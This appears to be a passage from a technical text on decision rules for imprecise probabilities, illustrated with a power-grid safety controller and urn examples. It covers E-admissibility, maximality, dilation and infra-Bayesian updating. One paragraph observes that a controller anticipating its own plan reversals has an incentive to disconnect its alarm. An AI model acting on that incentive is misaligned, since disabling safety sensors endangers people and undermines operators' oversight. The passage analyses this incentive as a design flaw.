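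The Hedge algorithm, a standard example, gives each of $N$ acts a weight, picks an act with probability proportional to its weight, and after each round reduces the weights of acts that did badly. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the learner sees how every act would have done, a suitably tuned Hedge has an expected regret of at most $\sqrt{T \ln N / 2}$ after $T$ rounds against any fixed sequence of losses. For three acts, this bound is about 0.074 per round after 100 rounds and 0.0074 after 10,000. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) uses Hedge to approximate rules that minimise the worst-case expected loss over a set of priors.

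The minimax regret rule for a single decision does not assure such improvement. If $p$ is really 0.5 and the controller never revises its credal set, running at full load costs 10 every evening, or 1,000 over 100 evenings. Halpern and Leung add learning by giving each distribution a weight, multiplying its regret by that weight, and updating the weights according to how well each distribution predicted the observations. Suppose the grid controller starts with equal weights and a surge occurs on the first evening. With regret measured as the shortfall from the best act, the largest weighted regrets are then 10 for Full load, 7.7 for Reduced load and 8 for Shutdown, so the controller switches to Reduced load. If the surge probability is the same every evening, the weights eventually concentrate on the true value and the controller maximises expected payoff.

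A learner whose average regret tends to zero may still make expensive mistakes early on, and some of them may be irreversible.

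## Rules that permit several acts

Except in ties, every rule described so far selects one act, even if the evidence doesn't settle how the acts rank. Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility only remove acts that compare badly across the credal set. They leave a shortlist, and the final choice from it has to be made some other way.

### Three tests for removing an act

- Interval dominance removes act $a$ if another act $b$ has a lower expectation above $a$'s upper expectation: $\underline{E}[X_b] > \overline{E}[X_a]$.
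- Maximality removes $a$ if some single act $b$ has a higher expectation under every distribution: $E_P[X_b] > E_P[X_a]$ for all $P \in \mathcal{P}$.
- E-admissibility removes $a$ unless there is at least one $P \in \mathcal{P}$ under which no act on the menu has a higher expectation than $a$.

Every E-admissible act is maximal, because if an act is best under some distribution, no other act beats it under all of them. Every maximal act survives interval dominance, because an act whose worst expectation exceeds another's best has the higher expectation under every distribution. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) shows that the converses fail, using six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70.

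| Bet | Heads | Tails | Range of expected payoff | Removed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | none |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | none |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | none |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | all three tests |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | E-admissibility |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | maximality and E-admissibility |

Even at its best, bet 4 is worth less than the sure 2.35 from bet 5. Bet 6's range of values overlaps with most of the others, but bet 1 is worth more at every probability in the interval. No single bet is worth more than bet 5 at every probability, but at each probability at least one of bets 1, 2 and 3 is.

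Bet 5 is also the worst-case rule's choice, so that rule can select an act that is not E-admissible. But its choice is always maximal, at least when the set is closed, as are those of the Hurwicz and minimax regret rules. A designer who hasn't decided among these three rules can therefore safely discard every act that is not maximal, but discarding every act that is not E-admissible might remove the one the eventual rule would select.

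On the grid, interval dominance removes nothing, because the highest lower expectation is Shutdown's 60 and no setting has an upper expectation below 60. Maximality removes nothing either. Reduced load remains because it is better than Full load when $p$ is above 0.4375 and better than Shutdown when $p$ is below 0.25. E-admissibility removes Reduced load, because Full load is the best setting up to $p = 0.4$ and Shutdown is the best from there on. Reduced load comes closest to being the best at $p = 0.4$, where it is worth 57 and the other two are each worth 60.

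Troffaes notes that better evidence can only remove acts from these shortlists. If the engineer learns that $p$ is below 0.4, maximality and E-admissibility both leave only Full load.

### Levi's case against pairwise comparison

Maximality compares acts two at a time, and its best-known defenders are Amartya Sen and Peter Walley. Isaac Levi, who proposed E-admissibility in 1974, thought pairwise comparison permits too much. In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (2006), he imagines two allied leaders, George and Tony, who must agree on what to do about a war. George wants to stay, Tony wants to leave at once, and both rank a phased withdrawal second. They value the outcomes alike and disagree only about the probabilities.

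Each leader's best option scores 1 and his worst scores 0. If the phased withdrawal scores below 0.5 for both leaders, Levi calls it second worst. No weighted average of the two opinions then ranks it first, because its average is below 0.5 while one of the other options averages at least 0.5. Levi concludes that the leaders must not choose it. If it scores at least 0.5 for both, some weighted average ranks it first, and Levi permits it. Maximality permits it in both cases, even if it scores 0.01 for both leaders.

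Reduced load is the same kind of compromise. On a scale from 0 for the worst setting to 1 for the best, it scores 0.1 at $p = 0.1$ (63, where the worst is 60 and the best is 90) and 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ (55, where the worst is 50 and the best is 60). The two scores average 0.3, and a compromise is the best setting somewhere between the corners only if that average is at least 0.5.

A defender of maximality can answer that whoever rejects an act should be able to name a better one. In Walley's theory, one act is better than another if the decision-maker would pay something to swap the second for the first. The controller would not pay to swap Reduced load for Full load or for Shutdown, because the first swap loses 5 at $p = 0.5$ and the second loses 3 at $p = 0.1$. So no single setting is better than Reduced load across the whole interval.

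Levi's side can point to an option better than Reduced load if mixtures are available. Running at full load with probability 0.2 and shutting down with probability 0.8 has an average payoff of 48 after a surge and 68 otherwise, which is 3 more than Reduced load in both cases. The mixture's average chance of causing harm is also lower, at 0.004 per surge compared with 0.005. A controller that sets the line every evening could get nearly the same result without randomizing by running at full load every fifth evening and shutting down on the others. This argument against Reduced load fails for a controller that acts once and may not randomize.

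The dispute is therefore largely about which options are available. The two rules agree if the credal set is closed and convex and the menu contains every mixture of its acts, a theorem of Walley's that Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues restate in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. The rules also agree on any menu of two acts, whatever the credal set.

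Because of that agreement, the result depends on whether the controller applies the harm limit before or after it tests for E-admissibility. If it applies the limit of 0.005 first, Full load is excluded, and Reduced load and Shutdown are both E-admissible, since Reduced load is now the best setting for $p$ below 0.25. If it tests for E-admissibility first, Full load's high payoff eliminates Reduced load, the limit then eliminates Full load, and only Shutdown is left. As with minimax regret, applying the limit first is easier to defend.

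### Open boundaries and axioms

Suppose the engineer knows that $p$ is at least 0.1 and strictly less than 0.4, so the set is not closed. Full load has a higher expectation than Shutdown at every $p$ in the set, but that expectation approaches 60 as $p$ approaches 0.4, so both settings have a worst-case score of 60. The worst-case rule therefore treats them as equal, while maximality and E-admissibility both remove Shutdown.

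Schervish and colleagues found a subtler case that separates E-admissibility from maximality. It has three states and three acts, one of which ties for best under exactly one distribution, on the edge of the set. If the set includes that distribution, the act is E-admissible. If not, the act is only maximal, though no mixture of the other two acts beats it under every distribution in the set. E-admissibility therefore distinguishes the two sets, while pairwise comparison does not, even when the agent can randomize. The difference hardly matters to an engineer, since no measurement can establish whether an interval includes its endpoint.

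De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, identified exactly which principles separate the rules. Both satisfy a condition that he calls Archimedean. It requires, among other things, that rejecting an act means being convinced that some alternative is better by a positive margin, though the decision-maker need not know which alternative or how large the margin is. Two further principles then distinguish the rules:

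- Mixing: if adding mixtures of an act's rivals to the menu would lead to its rejection, the decision-maker must reject it without them too.
- Binarity: a menu permits an act exactly when the act is permissible in a two-way choice against each of the others.

An Archimedean rule that satisfies mixing is E-admissibility for some set of distributions, and one that satisfies binarity is maximality. Reduced load illustrates the conflict between mixing and binarity, because it survives both of its two-way choices but would be eliminated if the 20–80 mixture were added to the menu. An Archimedean rule that satisfies both conditions maximises expected utility under a single distribution. A designer who wants to keep a credal set with more than one distribution must therefore give up either mixing or binarity. De Bock and de Cooman (2021) show in *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*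 that a certain judgement of independence has very strong consequences, which might be used to argue for mixing and hence for E-admissibility.

### Shortlists that exclude too little

If the upper end of the interval were 0.41, both rules would still permit Shutdown, even though it would be better than Full load by at most 1, at $p = 0.41$, and worse by as much as 30. One distribution at the edge of the set is enough to keep an act permissible, however badly the act does under the others. If the set contained every $p$ from 0 to 1 and Full load were worth a million without a surge, Shutdown would still be permissible because it is better when a surge is certain.

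On De Bock's reading, which partly answers this complaint, the rule has rejected the other acts but has not endorsed the ones on the shortlist, which the available information leaves incomparable. Incomparability is different from indifference. If the controller were indifferent between Full load and Shutdown, raising Shutdown's payoff from 60 to 61 would make Shutdown the better choice. But the raise changes nothing, because Full load is still better at low values of $p$ and worse at high ones. A long shortlist may therefore describe the evidence accurately, but it gives the controller little help in choosing the setting that the line still needs for the evening.

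### Offers that go wrong in combination

In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga argued that an agent's beliefs should be a single probability distribution, because an agent with a set of distributions may turn down two bets that together guarantee a profit.

| Contract | Surge | No surge | Expected value at $p = 0.1$ | Expected value at $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | +30 | −10 | −6 | 10 |
| N | −25 | +15 | 11 | −5 |
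| Both | +5 | +5 | 5 | 5 |

If a trader offers both contracts at once, accepting both beats declining both by 5 at every $p$, so maximality and E-admissibility rule out declining both. If the trader offers S today and N tomorrow, and the controller considers each offer alone, the rules permit it to decline both and forgo a certain gain of 5. If the trader reverses the payments, the rules also permit the controller to accept both contracts and lose 5 for certain.

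Schervish and colleagues proved that these rules never require an agent to accept a set of bets that loses for certain. If the bets lose in every state, their total expectation is negative under any distribution in the set, so at least one bet has a negative expectation under that distribution. The rules permit the agent to decline that bet. The result also covers the worst-case rule, but that rule does worse on the original offers. S and N have lower expectations of −6 and −5, so a worst-case controller that considers them one at a time must decline both, while a controller using maximality is permitted but not required to decline them.

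*Choosing from a point of view*, a University of Oxford lecture handout, lists three replies to the objection about sure losses. The first is that permitting a sure loss, unlike requiring one, is not a sign of irrationality. This defends the rule but does little to help the operator, whose controller must still accept or refuse each offer. Another reply is that such situations are rare and the rule may make up for the losses elsewhere. But a trader who knows the controller's interval can create these situations at will, even if they rarely arise naturally.

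The remaining reply is that an agent should choose a plan for the whole series of decisions and keep to it. This works for the two contracts, because any sensible plan accepts at least one of them, but it requires the controller to foresee the second offer and remember what it has declined. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, disputes Elga's argument about sequences of choices, and *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* offers a decision theory meant to meet his challenge.

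### Applying a rule to itself

An agent may have to decide how it will choose before it knows which decision it will face. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) ask whether choosing by a given decision rule is acceptable by that rule's own standard. The options they consider are picking strategies, each of which specifies one act for each decision that might arise.

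The worst-case rule can fail this test. Suppose a ball is drawn from an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. In one decision, the agent can take £10 if the ball is red, or £11 if it is black and £1 otherwise. In the other, the agent can take £10 if the ball is black or yellow, or £11 if it is red or yellow and £1 otherwise. The rule selects the £10 bet in both. Now suppose a fair coin will determine which decision the agent faces. Whatever the colour of the ball, always taking the £10 bet has an expected payoff of £5, and always taking the other bet has an expected payoff of £6. When choosing between strategies, the worst-case rule therefore rejects the only one that follows its recommendations for the two separate decisions.

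Pettigrew and colleagues think this counts against a rule, because it could hardly be irrational to follow the correct theory of rational choice. A defender could say that the rule was never meant for choices between strategies, but Pettigrew and colleagues reply that its proponents present it as a universal theory. A safety engineer could instead apply the rule once, to a complete policy, as infra-Bayesian agents do. The policy may then include acts that the rule would forbid if applied to them alone. The engineer would also need a description of the decisions the system will face, and the test case depends on known odds for those decisions.

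E-admissibility does better when it is applied to strategies. If the decision that comes up is independent of the state of the world, the rule permits a strategy exactly when some single distribution in the set makes the strategy's choice best in every decision that has a chance of arising. Suppose the controller will be offered either S or N. The best strategy is to accept only N if $p$ is below 0.25, to accept whichever contract is offered if $p$ is between 0.25 and 0.375, and to accept only S if $p$ is above 0.375. Declining both is not best at any $p$. The rule therefore excludes the pattern that Elga objected to, although it permits each refusal when the decisions are considered separately.

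Maximality gives the same verdict if the two offers are equally likely, because accepting whichever contract is offered then beats declining both by 2.5 at every $p$. If S has a 90 per cent chance of being the offer, no fixed strategy beats declining both at every $p$, so maximality permits declining both. Pettigrew and colleagues show that, if the probabilities of the possible decisions are precise and ties have probability zero, maximality permits only strategies that maximise expected utility under some distribution in the set.

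Pettigrew classed both rules as self-undermining in an earlier draft, *On choosing how to choose* (2023). Of the rules for sets that he considered, only maximising expected utility at the midpoint of the interval always recommended itself. The 2025 paper is less critical, because each rule approves of some of the strategies compatible with it. Both rules still often reject picking at random from the shortlist. They favour choosing one distribution from the set and using it for every decision.

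Pettigrew and colleagues ask how much that differs from the view that the evidence permits several distributions and an agent may adopt any one of them. The two may not differ in payoffs, but the harm test would still use the whole set.

### Choosing from the shortlist

People and institutions often settle in advance how they will handle hard choices. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein, 2023) describes this as a way to reduce the burden of deciding and the risk of error. The table applies several such methods to the grid, under the limit of 0.015. The last two columns give the expected payoff forgone relative to the best of the three settings.

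| Method | Result | Forgone at $p = 0.1$ | Forgone at $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the status quo (line at full load) | Full load | 0 | 10 |
| Keep the status quo (line shut) | Shutdown | 30 | 0 |
| Apply the worst-case rule | Shutdown | 30 | 0 |
| Use $p = 0.3$ for every decision | Full load | 0 | 10 |
| Toss a fair coin between Full load and Shutdown | either | 15 on average | 5 on average |
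| Ask an operator who can find out $p$, at a cost of 2 | the better setting | 2 | 2 |

The economist Truman Bewley proposed in 1986 that a decision-maker should leave the status quo only for an alternative that is better under every distribution. A controller following this rule is protected from the reversed contracts because it declines each of them, but it also declines S and N, so it can still miss a sure gain. How conservative the rule is depends on the status quo. Two controllers with the same evidence will choose differently if one line was running yesterday and the other was shut. Brief evidence that $p$ is below 0.4 would move the second controller to full load, and it would stay there after the evidence was withdrawn. Bewley's rule also fits maximality better than E-admissibility. If the line is at reduced load, E-admissibility requires the controller to leave that setting, although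 neither alternative is better throughout the interval.

Applying a second rule to the shortlist gives a definite answer but brings back that rule's way of handling ambiguity. If the shortlist contains all maximal acts and the second rule is the worst-case rule, the shortlist makes no difference, because the worst-case choice is always on it. With E-admissibility, the shortlist can make a large difference. Levi uses further criteria, such as security, to choose among E-admissible acts. Suppose the controller does this with the worst-case rule, and Standby is available with an expected payoff of $200p$. Full load and Standby are both worth about 67 when $p$ is one third, and Standby is better above that point, so Shutdown is no longer best at any $p$. The controller removes Shutdown from the list, compares the worst-case values of Full load (50) and Standby (20), and runs the line at full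 load, although it would have shut down if Standby had not been available.

So an option that the controller does not take can eliminate the most cautious setting. Under the minimax regret rule, Standby had the opposite effect. A designer who uses E-admissibility to build the shortlist has to check which options are on the menu as carefully as one who minimises regret.

Picking at random from the permitted acts takes little computation, but it ignores how bad a mistake would be. If each permitted act meets the harm limit separately, a coin toss cannot bring back an excluded setting, so the earlier reason for forbidding random choice no longer applies. But a controller that tosses a fair coin to decide whether to accept each reversed contract will accept both a quarter of the time, and then it is certain to lose 5.

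### When handing over is an act

A designer may prefer that the system ask a human whenever several acts remain. Pettigrew and colleagues ask why, if the system can consult an expert, that option wasn't included from the start. Once included, it has a payoff and a chance of harm like any other act, and the rules give different verdicts on it.

Suppose the operator can discover $p$ and choose the best setting, but asking the operator lowers the value by 2. Asking is then worth 88 at $p = 0.1$ and 58 at $p = 0.5$. Under the worst-case rule, the controller doesn't ask if asking lowers the value at all, because shutting down guarantees 60. Under the minimax regret rule, it asks as long as the reduction is below 10, the largest regret from Full load. With a reduction of 2, a Hurwicz controller asks if α is between 0.2 and about 0.93. Maximality permits asking, since no setting is better throughout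 the interval.

E-admissibility excludes asking the operator if the designer considers only one known value of $p$ at a time. Someone who already knew $p$ would gain nothing by asking, so at each $p$ some setting is better by 2. The designer can avoid this by including distributions over what the operator might find. If $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$ are equally likely, asking is worth 73 and Full load 70, so asking is E-admissible. Without those distributions, a system built to defer to people could exclude deferral from the acts it permits.

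All these figures assume that the operator can find out something the controller cannot. If the operator has only the same interval, asking costs 2 and does not reduce the ambiguity. The line also has to run at some setting while the operator decides. If it runs at full load for ten minutes, the chance of harm in those minutes counts against the limit. The verifier therefore has to test the handover like any other act, including every setting the operator might choose.

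## Dynamic inconsistency when evidence arrives

A controller with a credal set needs a way to revise the set when it receives evidence, such as an operator's report or a sensor's alarm. The usual method is to update every distribution by Bayes' rule and then apply the decision rule again. This never overturns a plan that was best beforehand when there is only one distribution, but it can with a credal set. The controller may prefer one plan at first and a different continuation later, even though the only change is an observation the plan already allowed for. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency.

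### A preference that reverses

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Suppose the probability $b$ of drawing black is between 1/6 and 1/2, as in the version of this urn in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002). A winning bet pays 1.

| Bet | Chance of winning, beforehand | Chance of winning, given "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Red or yellow | 0.50 to 0.83 | 0.40 to 0.67 |
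| Black or yellow | 0.67 | 0.33 to 0.60 |

Before the draw, the worst-case rule prefers black-or-yellow, which wins with probability 2/3 whatever $b$ is, to red-or-yellow, which may win with probability only 1/2. Then someone reveals that the ball is not yellow. Under each distribution, the probability of red becomes

$$P(\text{red} \mid \text{not yellow}) = \frac{1/3}{1/3 + b},$$

which is 2/3 at $b = 1/6$ and 0.4 at $b = 1/2$. Red now has a worst case of 0.4 and black a worst case of 1/3, so the rule prefers the bet on red. If the ball had been yellow, both bets would have paid 1. The bettor could therefore foresee that no possible answer would leave the original choice looking better than its rival.

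The preference reverses because the news removes a hedge. Yellow protected against there being few black balls, since fewer black balls meant more yellow ones. In general, a reversal requires that the worst distribution for the whole plan differ from the worst distribution for the part that remains.

This need not happen in the grid example. The sensor described earlier sounds an alarm before 80 per cent of surges and on 20 per cent of other evenings. With this sensor, the worst-case rule selects the plan "Shutdown after an alarm, Full load otherwise", whose expected payoff is $92 - 44p$, which is at least 70. The worst case is $p = 0.5$ both before and after the observation, so the controller carries out the plan.

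Now suppose an insurer pays the operator 500 for any surge that the sensor misses. Running at Full load whatever the sensor shows is then worth $100(1-p) + 500 \times 0.2p = 100$ at every $p$. Shutting down after an alarm is worth $92 + 56p$, which may be as low as 97.6, so the rule selects Full load throughout. If the alarm then sounds, the insurance can no longer pay, because the sensor has not missed a surge. The surge probability is now between 0.31 and 0.8, and Full load has a worst-case expectation of 20 against Shutdown's 60, so the controller abandons its plan and shuts the line down.

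### Dilation

Evidence can also turn a known probability into a wide interval. Let $X$ be the toss of a fair coin and $Y$ the toss of another coin, independent of the first, that lands heads with unknown probability $q$, anywhere from 0 to 1. Someone reveals whether the two coins match. The chance of a match is 1/2 for every $q$, so

$$P(X = \text{heads} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{\tfrac12 q}{\tfrac12} = q, \qquad P(X = \text{heads} \mid \text{no match}) = 1 - q.$$

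The probability of heads was exactly 1/2 before the message, but after either message it can be anything from 0 to 1. In 1993 Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman named this effect dilation.

Once the bettor knows that the coins match, a bet on $X$ is also a bet on $Y$, and the bettor has no information about $Y$'s bias. Both descriptions of the bet are accurate, but the updated set represents it as a bet on $Y$. This can look like an error because a message about the unknown coin seems to have destroyed good information about the fair one.

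Hearing the message can reverse the agent's decision. Suppose a bet costs 40 and pays 100 if $X$ is heads. Before the message, the bet's expected value is 10 under every distribution, so an agent using the worst-case rule accepts it. After either message, the expected value may be as low as −40, so the agent declines. An agent that can foresee this would pay up to 10 not to hear the message.

*Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees* (Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos, 2005) adapts an example of Seidenfeld's in which an agent pays extra to choose without information. The agent can pay 0.4 for a bet that a coin toss will match an uncertain event. For 0.35, it can see the coin first and then choose between betting on the event, betting against it and taking a sure 0.4. If the coin is fair and the event has a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, the matching bet is worth exactly 0.5 before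 the agent sees the coin. Once the agent sees the coin, either bet may be worth only 0.25, so it takes the sure 0.4. After subtracting the price, it expects to gain 0.1 without seeing the coin and 0.05 after seeing it, so it chooses the more expensive option.

### What information is worth

Whether information can be harmful depends on what the agent evaluates. Iskandar defines the value of information under the worst-case rule as the lower expectation of the best policy that can respond to a signal, minus the lower expectation of the best single act. This value is never negative if the available policies include those that ignore the signal. In the coin example, "accept the bet after either message" is such a policy, and it is worth 10, the same as betting without the message, so the message has zero value.

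A signal can have negative value if the agent has to respond to it. In Iskandar's example, one act yields 0, and the other yields 1 if the signal matches a hidden state and −1 if it does not. The set includes a distribution under which they always match and one under which they never do. An agent that can ignore the signal guarantees 0 by always taking the first act. An agent that must choose a different act for each of the signal's two values can guarantee only −0.5 in expectation.

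Information can also be worth more under the worst-case rule than under any single distribution in the set. Suppose two acts pay 1 and −1 in one state and the reverse in the other, and the set contains every distribution over the two states. Each act has a worst case of −1, while an agent that knew the state would always get 1, so perfect information is worth 2. Under any single distribution, it is worth at most 1. If the agent could randomize evenly between the acts, its guarantee without information would rise to 0, so perfect information would be worth 1 and the discrepancy would disappear. Even without randomizing, the discrepancy does not always arise. In Iskandar's model of treatments for the side effects of chemotherapy, perfect information was worth about £189 per patient under the worst-case rule and between £84 and £514 under single distributions.

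These values assume that the agent carries out the policy it evaluated. An agent that reconsiders after each message may be unable to follow "accept either way", even though that policy was formally available to it. Any remedy has to change the set of distributions, the agent's freedom to reconsider, or the update rule.

### Enlarging the set

One remedy changes the set until the worst case of a plan is always built from the worst cases of its parts. For a single observation $o$, a credal set is rectangular if it contains every distribution of the form

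$$P(\cdot) = \sum_o m(o)\, P_o(\cdot \mid o),$$

where the probabilities $m(o)$ come from one member of the set and each conditional distribution $P_o$ may come from a different member. With several observations, the same must hold at every step. For any payoff $X$,

$$\min_{P} E_P[X] = \min_{m} \sum_o m(o) \min_{P} E_P[X \mid o].$$

Epstein and Schneider proved that worst-case preferences that satisfy their other axioms are dynamically consistent exactly when the set of distributions is rectangular and the agent updates each distribution by Bayes' rule. Under these conditions, a planner can find the best continuation after each observation, replace it with its value and work backwards.

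Any set has a smallest rectangular set that contains it, but the extra members can contradict the evidence. In the urn, the chance of "not yellow" is between 1/2 and 5/6, and the chance of red given "not yellow" is between 0.4 and 2/3. Allowing every combination of these values lets the probability of red range from 0.2 to 0.56, although 30 of the 90 balls are known to be red. The worst-case probability of black-or-yellow falls from 0.67 to 0.44, while that of red-or-yellow stays at 0.5. The bettor now prefers red-or-yellow from the start, so the plan is consistent, but only because the original preference for known odds is gone. Epstein and Schneider conclude that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency problematic in settings of this kind.

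Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, explain why no method that works backwards could have kept that preference. Once the bettor learns that the ball is not yellow, the choice between red and black is the same whether or not yellow would have paid, so a bettor who considers only that remaining choice must pick the same colour in both cases. But people who prefer known odds bet on red when yellow pays nothing and on black when yellow pays.

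The insured grid has the same problem. The smallest rectangular set includes a distribution under which the sensor misses about 3 per cent of surges, although the engineer knows that it misses 20 per cent. This makes the insurance much less valuable in the worst case. "Full load throughout" drops from 100 to 65.4, and "Shutdown after an alarm" drops from 97.6 to 85.4. The controller selects the second plan and will carry it out, but its guarantee is lower than the evidence supports.

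Using the larger, rectangular set for the harm test would make that test stricter too. The probability of a surge without an alarm is at most 0.1 in the original set but can reach 0.148 in the rectangular set, so an act that is dangerous only in such a surge could fail a limit that it meets under the original set. Epstein and Schneider distinguish the probability laws that an agent considers possible from the set that represents its preferences, which also reflects how it reasons. A designer can follow that distinction by testing complete policies on the original set and using the rectangular set only to rank payoffs.

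Rectangularity also depends on the order in which the agent learns things. A set may be rectangular if the agent first learns whether the ball is yellow, but not if it first learns whether the ball is red. This is a limitation for an AI that chooses which sensor to consult. The condition fits best where the evidence concerns one step at a time, as in Epstein and Schneider's random walk, where the chance of moving up at each step lies in an interval regardless of earlier steps. An engineer who believes that the chance of a surge can change freely from evening to evening already has a rectangular set.

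### Keeping the plan or planning around its reversal

A designer can keep the set unchanged and commit the controller to its initial plan. On the insured grid, the controller would then run at full load after an alarm and keep its guarantee of 100. But it would be choosing an act with a worst-case expectation of 20 over one with a worst-case expectation of 60, because of money the insurer would have paid if the alarm had stayed silent. This violates consequentialism, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Commitment also requires a plan for every observation, and gives no guidance in situations the plan doesn't cover.

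The controller can instead predict its own later choices and pick the best plan that it will actually carry out. It predicts that it will shut down after an alarm, so it expects a guarantee of 97.6 instead of 100. In the coin example, such an agent gives up the full 10 unless it can avoid the message.

A controller that takes its future reversals into account when planning has a reason to disconnect its alarm, because without the alarm it would stay at full load and keep the higher guarantee. This incentive to avoid information is unwelcome in a safety system. Commitment removes it, but the controller then acts on the alarm less than its updated set of distributions warrants.

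### Updates that depend on the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff keep Bayes' rule but apply it to only some of the distributions. They choose the subset that keeps the planned act optimal, so the subset depends on both the plan and the menu. They prove that such an update exists for every worst-case preference and every event that has positive probability under every distribution in the set.

Their example uses an urn with 120 balls, of which 40 are the first colour and between 30 and 50 are each of the second and third. A ball is drawn, and the bettors learn that it is not the third colour. A bettor who would have won nothing on the third colour had planned to back the first, and so keeps only distributions that now give the first colour a probability of at least 1/2. A bettor who would also have won on the third colour had planned to back the second, and so keeps only distributions that give the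 first colour at most 1/2. A probability of exactly 1/2 supports both plans. But if the bettors can also choose a hedge that pays 19/36 on either remaining colour, the first bettor's plan requires a probability of at least 19/36 and the second's requires at most 17/36, so no single updated belief can support both.

On the insured grid, an update of this kind would have to discard every distribution that puts the chance of a surge after the alarm above 0.4. It would discard them because the operator holds an insurance contract, not because the alarm is evidence against them. If the harm test used the same reduced set, Full load's worst-case probability of harm would be 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008 instead of 0.016, so the contract would have made a dangerous act look safe.

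The infra-Bayesian update keeps all the distributions and records the forgone payoffs separately. Each member of the set becomes a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution, $\lambda$ a scale factor and $b$ an offset. The pair gives a payoff $f$ the value $\lambda E_\mu[f] + b$, and the agent takes the lowest value over all pairs. Let $L$ be 1 for histories compatible with the observation and 0 for the rest, and let $g$ be the payoff under the plan. In the notation of *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, the update is

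$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mu((1-L)g)\big).$$

The first part deletes the histories that the observation has ruled out, without rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The second adds the expected payoff from the deleted histories to the offset. A final step rescales all the values together so that a payoff of 0 everywhere has value 0 and a payoff of 1 everywhere has value 1.

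For the bettor who wins on yellow, learning "not yellow" has this effect:

| Distribution | Weight on red | Weight on black | Offset from yellow | Value of red | Value of black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 1/6$ | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| $b = 1/2$ | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The lowest values are 0.5 for red and 0.67 for black, the same as before the draw, so the bettor still prefers black. Rescaling changes these values to 0.4 and 0.6 but keeps their order. If yellow pays nothing, both offsets are 0 and the lowest values are 0.33 for red and 0.17 for black, so the bettor bets on red, as planned.

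Leaving the probabilities unscaled also lets the infra-Bayesian update preserve differences in how well the distributions predicted an observation. If one distribution gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, applying Bayes' rule to each would rescale them separately and treat them as equals afterwards. When every hypothesis is a single distribution, the infra-Bayesian update reduces to Bayes' rule.

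Infra-Bayesian updating again gives up consequentialism, so two controllers with identical evidence can choose differently because of payoffs that neither can now receive. After the alarm, an infra-Bayesian controller on the insured grid adds the insurance value to its calculation and runs at full load. Kosoy accepts this because guarantees for learning agents are stated relative to the initial prior, so an algorithm designed to meet them should remain consistent with that prior. This argument is persuasive if the initial set of distributions was well chosen, but less so if the designer has since found a mistake in it.

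### Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein used these problems to attack the whole approach in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature: A Critical Assessment* (2009). They argued that an ambiguity-averse agent must reverse its plans, let forgone payoffs influence its choices, or turn down free information, and that each of these is too strange for a theory of rational choice. They preferred to explain the urn choices as a rule of thumb that people had learned elsewhere, for example from bets against better-informed opponents, and misapplied in the laboratory.

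Marciano Siniscalchi's reply, *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (2009), treats the same results as ordinary trade-offs. He argued that information still has positive value under ambiguity, but that commitment does too. An agent that cannot bind itself to a good plan may refuse information that would lead it to abandon the plan, much as people keep tempting food out of the house.

Siniscalchi's reply explains the refusal without treating the agent as confused, but in the coin example the agent still loses 10 under every distribution if it hears the message and reconsiders. The critique is therefore strongest against a system that updates every distribution, reconsiders freely and has no protection against its own reversals. It is weaker against a system that commits to a policy, but the designer of such a system must be willing to defend choices based on forgone payoffs.

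### What people do when evidence arrives

Experiments have tested some of both sides' assumptions about which behaviour is normal. In *A dynamic Ellsberg urn experiment*, Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort (2012) asked participants to choose bets on a three-colour urn before and after imagining a partial disclosure. About 73 per cent chose in line with consequentialism, but only 32.2 per cent chose in line with dynamic consistency. Among ambiguity-averse participants, only 14.5 per cent chose in line with dynamic consistency. Participants who violated either principle were also less confident in their answers.

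*Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in Rotterdam in which 157 participants received real information and could win €10. A first bag held 33 red cards and 67 blue or yellow ones in unknown proportions, and choices from it revealed each person's attitude to ambiguity. A second bag held two sets of cards, each with the same colour composition as the other and made up like the first bag. One set had odd numbers and the other had even numbers, and participants chose a colour for each. Betting on blue for odd cards and yellow for even ones was a hedge, because it gave 67 winning cards out of 200 whatever the proportions. Betting on red for both gave 66. The experimenters then announced whether the card drawn was odd or even, which removed the hedge, and participants chose again.

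An ambiguity-averse person who keeps to the plan stays with blue or yellow, while one who considers only the remaining possibilities switches to red. Of the ambiguity-averse participants who had hedged, 17 switched to red and 4 kept their plan. Across all 51 ambiguity-averse participants, 47 per cent violated dynamic consistency and 26 per cent violated consequentialism. Among the 66 ambiguity-neutral participants, both figures were 21 per cent.

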